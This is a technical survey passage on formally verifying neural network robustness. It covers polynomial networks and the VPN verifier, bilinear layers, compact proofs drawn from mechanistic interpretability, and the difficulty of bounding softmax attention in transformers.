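This example is unusually favorable to the eigenvalue bound. The two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so f grows at the same rate in every direction. The bound replaces the box with the ball through its corners, and it stays exact here because f reaches its maximum at those corners. For the function x1² on a box with n inputs, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the corners lie at distance √n from the center, so the eigenvalue bound is n although the true maximum is 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound would be 3,072 times too large, while interval arithmetic would be exact.

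### Bounding products

With several layers, a verifier can go back to bounding one operation at a time. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, the smallest and largest values of xy are among the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. This interval rule is exact for one product of independent variables, but it becomes loose when the factors depend on the same inputs. For example, if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then (1 + x)(1 − x), which equals 1 − x², lies between 0.99 and 1, but the interval rule gives a range of 0.81 to 1.21.

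The error grows with the degree. The fourth power of this product has eight factors and lies between 0.96 and 1, but the interval rule gives a range of 0.43 to 2.14, which is more than 40 times as wide.

Linear bounds keep some of the connection to the inputs. The ones that GenBaB uses for products are called the McCormick planes, and there is one for each corner of the rectangle of possible values:

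xy ≥ cx + ay − ac,  xy ≥ dx + by − bd,
xy ≤ dx + ay − ad,  xy ≤ cx + by − bc.

Together they form the tightest convex enclosure of the product on that rectangle. To find the largest gap, let p and s be the positions of x and y within their ranges, measured from 0 to 1. The product exceeds the higher of the two lower planes by

(b − a)(d − c) × the smaller of ps and (1 − p)(1 − s).

The second factor has a maximum of ¼, reached when both variables are at the midpoints of their ranges. The upper planes have the same largest gap, so the error is at most one-quarter of the product of the two widths. Halving one range halves this limit, and halving both divides it by four.

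### VPN: making the margin convex

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, introduced VPN, which they describe as the first verification algorithm for this kind of network. Their networks have no activation functions. The first layer computes h1 = W1x, and each later layer multiplies the previous one, element by element, by another linear function of the original input:

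hn = hn−1 ∗ (1 + Wn·x).

The degree therefore rises by one per layer instead of doubling. A network of degree N has N such layers.

VPN treats the whole margin as one smooth function on a box and makes it convex. If li and ui are the limits on input i, VPN adds

α[(x1 − l1)(x1 − u1) + … + (xn − ln)(xn − un)].

Each product is zero at the ends of its range and negative in between, so the new function never lies above the margin inside the box. Adding the products also adds 2α to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which raises every eigenvalue by 2α. If no eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian is below −2α anywhere in the box, the new function is convex. Gradient descent can then find its minimum, which is a lower bound on the margin.

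In the two-neuron example, proving an upper limit on f means minimizing −f, whose Hessian has both eigenvalues equal to −4. With α = 2 the new function is

−2·x1² − 2·x2² + 2(x1² − 1) + 2(x2² − 1) = −4,

so f is at most 4. When all the ranges are equally wide, the added term is the multiplier term from the ball problem, applied to the ball through the corners of the box.

To choose α, VPN bounds the Hessian's eigenvalues over the whole box. It propagates intervals through the formulas for the second derivatives and builds one matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is no larger than that of any possible Hessian. It then estimates this matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. For STL10, a photograph dataset with 27,648 input values per image, the matrix would have about 764 million entries. VPN uses the network's structure to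 compute the matrix-vector products directly, without storing the matrix.

If the bound is too weak, VPN splits the widest input range in half and tries again on each part. This makes it complete in principle, but splitting helps very little with images. If every input can change by up to ε, the added term's magnitude is at most αnε². Halving the range of one pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image lowers this limit by only one part in 4,096, so the first bound has to be nearly strong enough already.

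The guarantee also assumes that both numerical methods have converged. The power method approaches its answer from below, and gradient descent approaches the minimum from above, so stopping either one early makes the result too optimistic. However, α is usually larger than necessary because the intervals for the second derivatives are loose.

### How far VPN got

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared VPN on degree-two networks with Gurobi, which can solve nonconvex quadratic problems exactly. On a CIFAR-10 network with 16 hidden units and ε = 1/255, VPN took about 1 second per image and Gurobi took 250. Both proved robustness for 277 of the 460 correctly classified images and found counterexamples for the other 183. At ε = 4/255, VPN left five images undecided, while Gurobi settled all of them in 88 seconds per image. Gurobi ran out of memory on STL10, where VPN took between 1 and 5 seconds.

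Each of these problems involves optimizing a quadratic function over a box, which is NP-hard in the worst case, but a standard solver finished every one that fit in memory. Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor guide to practical difficulty for networks this small.

The next table shows verified accuracy in percent on convolutional networks. DeepT-Fast, an earlier method developed for transformers, bounds products more tightly than intervals do. The last column gives the share of images on which attacks failed.

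| Network | ε | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.015 | 0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 1/255 | 0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 2/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

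Interval bounds alone proved nothing on any of these networks. VPN came close to the ceiling at small radii, but on the degree-4 CIFAR-10 network it fell from 45.5% to 16.5% when the radius doubled. Doubling ε quadruples ε² and, for degrees above two, also widens the intervals for the second derivatives, which tends to require a larger α.

An appendix to *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) pairs MNIST polynomial networks with ReLU networks with about as many parameters. Each polynomial network's degree equals the number of ReLU layers in its partner. VPN verified the polynomial networks, and the ReLU figures are published β-CROWN results. Each cell gives verified accuracy and its upper bound, in percent.

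| Degree | Parameters | Polynomial network, VPN | ReLU network, β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 118 thousand | 24.7 of 81.1 | 69.9 of 84.2 |
| 5 | 318 thousand | 88.0 of 91.1 | 77.4 of 90.1 |
| 8 | 151 thousand | 0.0 of 80.2 | 62.0 of 82.0 |
| 8 | 440 thousand | 0.6 of 91.6 | 73.5 of 91.1 |

The polynomial network did better in one of the four pairs, a degree-5 network tested at the smaller radius of 0.015. At degree 8, VPN verified almost none of the images, although attacks failed on 80% to 92% of them. The networks were about as resistant to attack as their ReLU counterparts, so the problem was loose bounds, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute to interval errors that accumulate with each layer.

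Verification also gets harder with more inputs, as three degree-4 networks trained on STL10 images of different sizes show at ε = 1/255. With 96 × 96 pixels, VPN verified 4.8% of the images, and at most 10.6% were provable. With 32 × 32 pixels, it verified 17.9%, and at most 18.0% were provable. Using the smaller images reduced ordinary accuracy only from 35.1% to 31.8%.

### General-purpose verifiers on polynomial networks

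Since 2022, general-purpose verifiers have gained support for powers and products. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 22 polynomial problems whose correct answers were known in advance.

To build a problem, they chose a point on the decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores. They then moved away from the boundary by slightly more than the perturbation radius and used the end point as the test input. They separately confirmed that no other part of the boundary entered the input set. The property therefore held by a small margin that they could control.

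α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the 22 properties within the limit of 600 seconds, and NeuralSAT proved 11. PyRAT proved none, and Marabou and nnenum don't support the operations in these networks. On 31 ReLU problems with radii close to the largest provable one, α,β-CROWN solved 19. The two sets differ in size and difficulty, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but polynomial layers clearly no longer need a dedicated verifier. The test did not include VPN, so it can't show which approach copes better with high degrees.

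### Counting the candidates for the nearest point

A verifier can compute the distance from the input to the decision boundary instead of the smallest margin within a given radius. If this distance is larger than the radius, the network is robust within that radius of the input. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) study this version in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*. They use Euclidean distance, so their input sets are balls.

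At the nearest point x of the boundary, the line from the input x0 must meet the boundary at a right angle. This gives n + 1 equations for the n coordinates of x and a multiplier λ:

m(x) = 0,  x − x0 + λ∇m(x) = 0.

The solutions include the nearest point, but also points that are only locally nearest, farthest points, and solutions with complex coordinates. If m is a polynomial, the total number of solutions is the same for almost every x0. This number is the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary. In the plane, it is 2 for a circle, 3 for a parabola and 4 for an ellipse that isn't a circle.

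In the two-neuron network with squares, the inputs where f equals a given positive limit form a circle. Two such neurons with arbitrary weights normally give an ellipse or a hyperbola and a count of 4, so the example is favorable in this way too.

The count matters for homotopy continuation, a method that finds all the solutions. It starts from a system of equations with known solutions and follows each solution while gradually changing the system into the one to be solved. The verifier then picks the nearest real solution. With several classes, it can treat each wrong class separately, because the nearest boundary point found this way always lies on a true boundary between classes.

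For one hidden layer with activation t^d, let m be the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. Alexandr and colleagues prove that for almost all weights the count is

d[1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)].

For squares, every term in the brackets is 1, so the count is 2m. The candidates are also easy to find, because expressing the equations in terms of the eigenvectors of Q reduces them to a single polynomial equation in λ of degree 2m.

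For s hidden layers that are all at least as wide as the input, the margin has degree D = d^s and the count is

D[1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)^(n−1)].

An MNIST picture has 784 input values, which gives the following numbers:

| Network with 784 inputs | Degree of the margin | Candidate points |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 100 squares | 2 | 200 |
| One layer of squares, width 784 or more | 2 | 1,568 |
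| One layer of cubes, width 784 or more | 3 | 3.1 × 10^236 |
| Two layers of squares, both at least 784 wide | 4 | 2.3 × 10^374 |
| Three layers of squares, all at least 784 wide | 8 | 4.8 × 10^662 |

Listing every candidate is far from feasible even for one wide layer of cubes. Writing out the polynomial also becomes impractical as its degree rises. A general polynomial in 784 variables has 308,505 coefficients at degree two, about 16 billion at degree four and about 3.7 × 10^18 at degree eight.

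Narrow layers can reduce the count. If the second of two layers of squares has a single neuron, the count for 784 inputs is 3,136, but the margin then depends on the first layer only through one number. Alexandr and colleagues computed the count for some small networks. With five inputs and two layers of squares, it is 484 if both layers have at least five neurons and 260 if the second has only three.

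These numbers measure the work of one exact method. They are not a lower limit for all methods. A margin of the form

m(x) = c1·x1⁴ + … + cn·xn⁴ − C

illustrates the difference. If all the coefficients ci are positive, this function is convex, and ordinary convex optimization quickly finds its minimum over a ball. Yet for almost all choices of the coefficients, its boundary has the largest count possible at degree four, 2.3 × 10^374 for 784 inputs. VPN and α,β-CROWN also avoid listing candidates, since a proof needs only a good enough lower bound.

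Many of the candidates are complex, so they can't be the nearest point. For random networks with one infinitely wide layer and a fixed number of inputs n, the expected number of real candidates grows no faster than d^(n/2) as the degree d rises, while the total number grows like d^n. The smaller number of real candidates doesn't reduce the work in homotopy continuation, because the method has to follow the complex solutions too before it's clear which ones end up real.

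Alexandr and colleagues tested their verifier on networks with eight inputs, two classes and hidden layers of 6 or 10 neurons. As in SoundnessBench, they trained the networks to be wrong at planted points, and the verifier correctly rejected all 80 properties with planted counterexamples. The verifier took less than 0.06 seconds per problem with squaring activations and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubing activations. Its answers are exact only if the computer follows every solution correctly, because losing the nearest point could lead to a false proof.

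Training can also lower the count. Alexandr and colleagues added a penalty that pushed a two-input quadratic network toward a simpler boundary, and the count fell from 4 to 2. Both numbers are tiny, so this shows only that such a penalty can work. It remains unclear whether it could simplify a deep network without making it much less accurate.

### Attention without softmax

Alexandr and colleagues also computed the count for lightning self-attention, a form of attention without softmax. For an input matrix X with one column per token, the layer outputs

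V·X(XᵀAX),

where V and A contain the trained weights. Every entry is a polynomial of degree three in the entries of X. A linear layer then computes scores for two classes.

The table compares the largest count they found for each input size with the count for a general cubic polynomial in the same number of variables.

| Input values | General cubic | Largest count for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 39 |
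| 6 | 189 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 |

The attention layers always had fewer candidates than a general cubic, and the number depended heavily on how the input was split into tokens. With ten input values, two tokens of five numbers each gave up to 1,155 candidates, but five tokens of two numbers gave at most 117. Restricting the rank of A also lowered the count. With two tokens of five numbers and a single output row in V, it fell from 255 at full rank to 20 at rank one. A low-rank layer depends on only a few combinations of its inputs, so most directions in the input space don't affect the boundary.

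Many terms of a general cubic never appear in these layers, which explains part of the gap, and Alexandr and colleagues call the comparison coarse. The largest count also keeps rising with the input size, and ten input values are far fewer than a language model processes for even one token. In a model with many such layers, each layer would multiply the degree by three.

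## Bilinear layers and proofs drawn from a model's weights

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Removing softmax makes the attention layers polynomial. To make the feed-forward layers polynomial too, we can replace them with bilinear layers,

P((W1x) ⊙ (W2x)),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element and the weight matrix P combines the products. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed this because bilinear layers perform well in language models and researchers can analyze their weights with linear algebra. Separately, other researchers have used what they understand about a model's weights to shorten proofs about its behavior.

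### One symmetric matrix per output

Let w and v be the rows of W1 and W2 that belong to one neuron. The neuron outputs

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

Transposing the matrix wvᵀ doesn't change this number, so we can replace it with the average of wvᵀ and its transpose, which is symmetric. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of neurons, so adding up their matrices with the same weights gives one symmetric matrix Q for that output. If Q has eigenvalues λ1, …, λn and perpendicular eigenvectors e1, …, en of length 1, the output is

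xᵀQx = λ1(e1·x)² + … + λn(en·x)².

No term mixes two eigenvectors, so we can study each one's contribution separately. If the layer has biases, appending a constant 1 to x turns them into ordinary weights.

For example, one bilinear neuron can multiply the two sums from the two-neuron network:

(x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2².

Here wvᵀ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Averaging it with its transpose gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. The eigenvalues are therefore 1 and −1, and the eigenvectors point along the two input axes.

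### Gated layers are nearly bilinear

Many language models already use gated linear units, which have the same three matrices but apply an activation function to one of the two factors. In GEGLU this function is GELU, and in SwiGLU it is SiLU, also called Swish. Since SiLU is t·sigmoid(t), a SwiGLU neuron computes

(w·x)(v·x) · sigmoid(v·x).

A SwiGLU neuron is a bilinear neuron times a number between 0 and 1. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Gemma 2 uses GEGLU, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025).

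Bilinear layers spread after *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared them with alternatives in a transformer with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. The model had to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made them a third narrower to keep the parameter count and computation equal. Bilinear layers did better than ReLU and GELU but slightly worse than SwiGLU and GEGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the success of gated layers.

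In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the comparison using six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The table gives the loss in both experiments, where lower is better. The columns come from different tasks, so losses can be compared only within a column.

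| Feed-forward layer | Shazeer, filling in text | Pearce and colleagues, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 1.679 | not tested |
| ReLU | 1.677 | not tested |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU (ReLU on one factor) | 1.645 | 1.332 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.321 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | not tested |

On TinyStories, SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear model. But bilinear layers ran faster, and with equal training time the two models' losses were nearly the same (1.337 and 1.336). Pearce and colleagues warn that a more efficient implementation might change this.

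In a larger trial, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports on language models with 500 million parameters, trained on web text. The polynomial version, which had bilinear feed-forward layers and also replaced softmax attention, needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. The paper lists several caveats and puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better.

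A small gap in loss can matter a lot in a large model. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, in models with up to 30 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size and reached 1% of the training loss, which could be equivalent to 20 to 25% of the pretraining. On TinyStories, bilinear layers were 1.2% behind SwiGLU. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that includes bilinear layers at the 30-billion scale, so we don't know how their gap would change with size.

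### Converting a trained model

Developers may be able to convert an existing model to bilinear layers instead of training one from scratch. Swish has an adjustable form, t·sigmoid(βt), which is SiLU when β = 1. When β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is t/2 and the layer is bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, used this to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. The final loss was the same whether they set β to 0 at once or lowered it gradually.

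| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear model should be compared with the fine-tuned original, because TinyLlama was pretrained on a different mix of text. The remaining gap in loss is 0.06, and the bilinear model was still improving when training stopped. A later run with 400 million tokens left a gap of about 0.05. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) nevertheless assumes that a bilinear version of LLaMA-3-8B would need pretraining from scratch. The TinyLlama result suggests otherwise, but that model is about one-seventh as large and was compared only on loss.

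Pearce, Dooms and Rigg point out that conversion may also change what the model has learned and how it computes its answers. A proof about the converted model would therefore not apply to the original.

### Evidence that they are easier to interpret

Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST and computed Q for each digit's score. Only a small fraction of Q's eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit barely changed the accuracy. Many eigenvectors look like strokes. For the digit 5, the first two respond to the horizontal bar at the top and the next two to the lower part.

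A picture that looks meaningful is weak evidence, but one test of the method had a known answer. In a public challenge, researchers had to work out how a network labeled MNIST images. The hidden rule was whether an image closely resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found that Q had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

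They also used eigenvectors to design patterns that, when added to images of other digits, make a classifier mistake those digits for a 3. This took no training and no runs of the network. Weights can therefore help find counterexamples, although finding counterexamples is easier than proving that none exist.

For language models, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into features, few of which are active at once. One feature in a six-layer TinyStories model activates after words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Those two terms alone have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's strength, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. In three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. But the result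 depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, though the autoencoder's other quality measures hardly changed.

We can analyze ordinary layers in a similar way if we first approximate them. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) fits quadratic functions to trained feed-forward layers and decomposes those functions into eigenvectors. A proof based on such a fit would also need to bound the fitting error. Bilinear layers don't have this error because they are already quadratic.

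### Are they easier to verify?

A proof has to cover the worst input, so a correlation, which describes typical inputs, is not enough. If we keep only the largest eigenvalues of Q, the discarded terms can change the output by at most Λ|x|², where Λ is the largest discarded eigenvalue in absolute value. This bound can be far above the typical error. For example, if the input has 512 coordinates of typical size 1, and half of the discarded eigenvalues are 0.01 and half are −0.01, the discarded terms add up to about 0.3 for a random input. They reach about 5 for an input that points along one of the discarded eigenvectors.

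For a single layer, a verifier can find the exact minimum over a ball, because the output is a quadratic function. The eigenvectors can also help on a box. In the example, writing the output as x1² − x2² shows that it is at most 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A verifier that treats x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 as independent numbers between −2 and 2 gets an upper bound of 4, and so do the standard linear bounds on a product. This example is favorable because the eigenvectors are parallel to the sides of the box. In general, a bilinear layer on a box is as hard to verify as a layer of squares.

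In a deep network, a verifier usually has to bound each neuron separately. With ranges of width r, the largest error is r²/4 for a product and r/4 for a ReLU neuron whose range is centered on zero. When r = 0.1, the errors are 0.0025 for the product and 0.025 for ReLU, but when r = 4, they are 4 and 1. Narrow ranges therefore favor bilinear neurons. However, many ReLU neurons are stable and add no error, while a bilinear neuron adds some whenever both factors can vary.

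SwiGLU is a more relevant comparison for language models. A verifier has to bound both its activation function and its product. A bilinear layer has no activation function, so it needs one approximation per neuron instead of two. This is a reason to expect looser requirements on the rest of the proof. A fair test would train the same model with each layer and run the same verifier on both, but no such test appears to exist. Pearce and colleagues say only that one "could plausibly prove bounds" using the weights that an explanation leaves out. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of VPN with β-CROWN, which mostly favored the ReLU networks.

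### What survives in a deep model

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decompose a network of several bilinear layers backwards. They find the eigenvectors of the last layer, treat each as an output of the layer before, and find the eigenvectors that determine it. This decomposition reproduces the network exactly, and on a two-layer MNIST model the results were still readable. But each layer multiplies the number of eigenvectors by the model's width. A network as wide and deep as TinyLlama (width 2,048, 22 layers) would have about 7 × 10^72 eigenvectors for every output.

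**Residual connections.** Transformers add each layer's output to its input. For one layer this only adds a linear term, which fits into Q after appending a constant 1 to x. To see the effect on two layers, take a single number x and let the layers add 0.1 times the square of their input. The result is

x + 0.2x² + 0.02x³ + 0.001x⁴.

The degree is four, as it would be without residual connections, but for x between −1 and 1 the last two terms are tiny, so a proof could bound them crudely. The residual connection helps only if the inputs stay small enough, because at x = 10 the four terms are 10, 20, 20 and 10, and none is negligible.

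**Normalization.** RMS normalization, the usual kind in recent language models, divides x by its root-mean-square size s. Without biases, both factors of a bilinear neuron are divided by s, so the output is xᵀQx/s². The square root in s disappears, and s² is itself quadratic in x. The condition that this output exceeds a limit c is then equivalent to

xᵀQx − c·s² > 0,

which is again a quadratic condition. Adding the residual connection makes it cubic, because the linear term is multiplied by s² as well. Further layers produce ratios of polynomials whose degrees keep rising. Normalization therefore complicates the algebra less than one might expect, but it does nothing to stop the growth in degree.

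An attention score is the product of two linear functions of the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the score is exactly quadratic in a change to the input if no normalization comes first. Applying softmax to the scores gives a function that isn't polynomial. Replacing softmax attention with the cubic attention from the previous section would keep everything polynomial, but each pair of attention and bilinear layers would multiply the degree by six, bringing it to about 10^17 after 22 pairs.

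So the exact description is useful for each layer but not for the whole model. A proof about a deep bilinear model has to work layer by layer and control how errors build up between layers, as it would for any other architecture.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how much an understanding of a model's weights can shorten a proof. They proved that the model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b, which is a different kind of property from local robustness.

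Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and computes b, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes very long, while returning 0 without looking at the model is immediate but uninformative. A useful explanation of the weights should allow a program that is faster than the first and gives a higher bound than the second.

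The models were transformers with one attention head, softmax, and no feed-forward or normalization layers. Their task was to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

All the models work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the attention head have almost no effect.

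There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. If a model is right on certain sequences containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the program can reuse most intermediate results.

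To avoid even the cubic growth, the program has to bound parts of the model separately. Suppose it needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing f and g separately is quick, but it lets y take a different value in each, much as interval bounds let two neurons take incompatible values. If g depends mostly on y, the program can average g over z, add that average to f, and bound only the small remainder separately. This is the "averaging step" in the table.

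| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with quick approximations of attention scores and direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The bound falls quickly for proofs shorter than the cubic one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic, and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

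### Why small errors add up

The matrix of attention scores is an example of where the short proofs lose accuracy. It is the product of four weight matrices. Its largest singular value is about 620 times the second, so one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", describes it almost completely. But multiplying out the four matrices takes time, which the program can save by approximating each matrix separately and assuming the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the proof useless.

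A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The models have an internal width of 32, so each entry in a product of four such matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the leftover errors have size δ and random signs, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 181δ⁴. A proof that uses only the size of the errors has to allow for a sum as large as 32,768δ⁴.

Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. The leftover weights look like noise, and there may be no short proof that noise cancels. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, but formal verification would not count such arguments as proofs. Bilinear layers don't remove this problem, because discarding eigenvalues in the earlier example leaves the same gap between typical and worst-case error.

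### Proofs for networks with ReLU layers

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 possible input pairs.

The program uses the explanation to build an idealized network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. Because the problem is symmetric, running this network once gives its margin on every input. The program then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right too. The bound is still valid if the explanation is wrong, though it may be weaker.

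The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Inspection showed that many of these failures occurred because the networks did not quite follow the proposed algorithm. An older explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues consider this a strength of the method, because it exposed gaps in the older explanation that tests intervening on a network's internals had not revealed.

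Someone had to work out each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, the next layer can stretch this error by its Lipschitz constant K and add a new error of its own:

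new error ≤ K·ε + error added by this layer.

On a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises because the method uses a crude bound for features that interact inside a ReLU neuron.

A bilinear layer would let us describe those interactions exactly, because its output is a sum over pairs of features with weights that we can compute in advance. But it would not remove the factor K. A bilinear layer becomes steeper as its input grows, so it has no single Lipschitz constant. We would first have to bound the size of the input, which normalization before the layer would do.

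### The missing bilinear proof

No compact proof for a bilinear model seems to have been published. Addition modulo 59 would be a natural place to start. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied this task in small transformers with constant attention and a ReLU layer. These models represent the two numbers as angles. The ReLU layer receives cos θ and sin θ, up to a common factor, for an angle θ that depends on the sum of the two numbers, and has to produce cos 2θ and sin 2θ.

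Yip and colleagues found that a layer of 512 ReLU neurons doubles an angle, which a single neuron can't do, by approximating an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle. This description let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every pair of inputs.

For a bilinear layer, the bilinear neuron from the start of this section is enough. With x1 = cos θ and x2 = sin θ, it outputs

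(cos θ + sin θ)(cos θ − sin θ) = cos²θ − sin²θ = cos 2θ,

and a second neuron can compute sin 2θ as 2·sin θ·cos θ. There is no integral to approximate, so the proof could be much shorter if a trained network used these neurons. That isn't guaranteed. Gromov gave a formula in 2023 for networks that solve the same task with squares, but Yip and colleagues consider the evidence that trained networks follow it insufficient. A proof would have to bound the difference between the formula and the trained weights, and that is the step at which errors without a clear structure have weakened the other compact proofs.

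## Transformers with softmax attention

Gross and colleagues wrote their compact proofs for transformers with a single attention head. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads, normalization and a feed-forward layer. A verifier has to carry bounds through all of these, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries into the next.

### One block, step by step

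A block receives one list of numbers for each token. Three weight matrices turn token i's list into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score between tokens i and j is

s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d,

where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns the scores of token i into positive weights a_i1, a_i2, … that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average a_i1·v_1 + a_i2·v_2 + …

Multiplying by the weight matrices is linear, so the attention scores are the first step that is hard to bound. In GPT-2, each score is the sum of 64 products of two uncertain numbers. Many of these products partly cancel, but a verifier that bounds each one separately doesn't account for the cancellation. For example, if q = (x, x) and k = (y, −y), the score is xy − xy, which is always 0. If x and y are between −1 and 1, bounding the two products separately gives a range of −2 to 2.

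Softmax then exponentiates the scores, so a moderate range of scores can produce a wide range of attention weights. With three tokens and scores between −1 and 1, each weight can be anywhere from 0.063 to 0.787. If the scores range from −3 to 3, each weight can be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.995, which is almost the full range from 0 to 1.

The next step multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. A verifier can fail to enforce that the weights sum to 1. If all three tokens had the value 1, the output would be exactly 1, but weights that vary independently between 0.063 and 0.787 allow outputs from 0.19 to 2.36. The verifier can limit this error because a weighted average always lies within the range of the values.

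Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds are so loose that all the numbers might be equal, the standard deviation might be 0, and the quotient has no useful bound. On BERT-tiny, a text model with 4.4 million parameters, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports interval bounds about 10^15 wide after this step, though the true outputs are far smaller. After normalization, n numbers sum to 0 and their squares sum to n, so none can exceed √(n − 1) in absolute value before the layer rescales them. A verifier can therefore cut its bounds off at that value, which is 11.3 for BERT-tiny and 27.7 for GPT-2 small.

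The paper measured how much using these two facts tightens the output bounds of a small two-block transformer. The table gives the average width of the bounds.

| What the verifier uses | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| Limits on normalized values | 1.10 | 8.3 |
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.70 | 656 |
| Both | 0.70 | 7.6 |

Bounds can be uninformative even when they do not explode. On a model with 265,000 parameters, the width of the bounds was about 234 at every radius from 0.01 to 0.1, so they no longer reflected the size of the perturbation.

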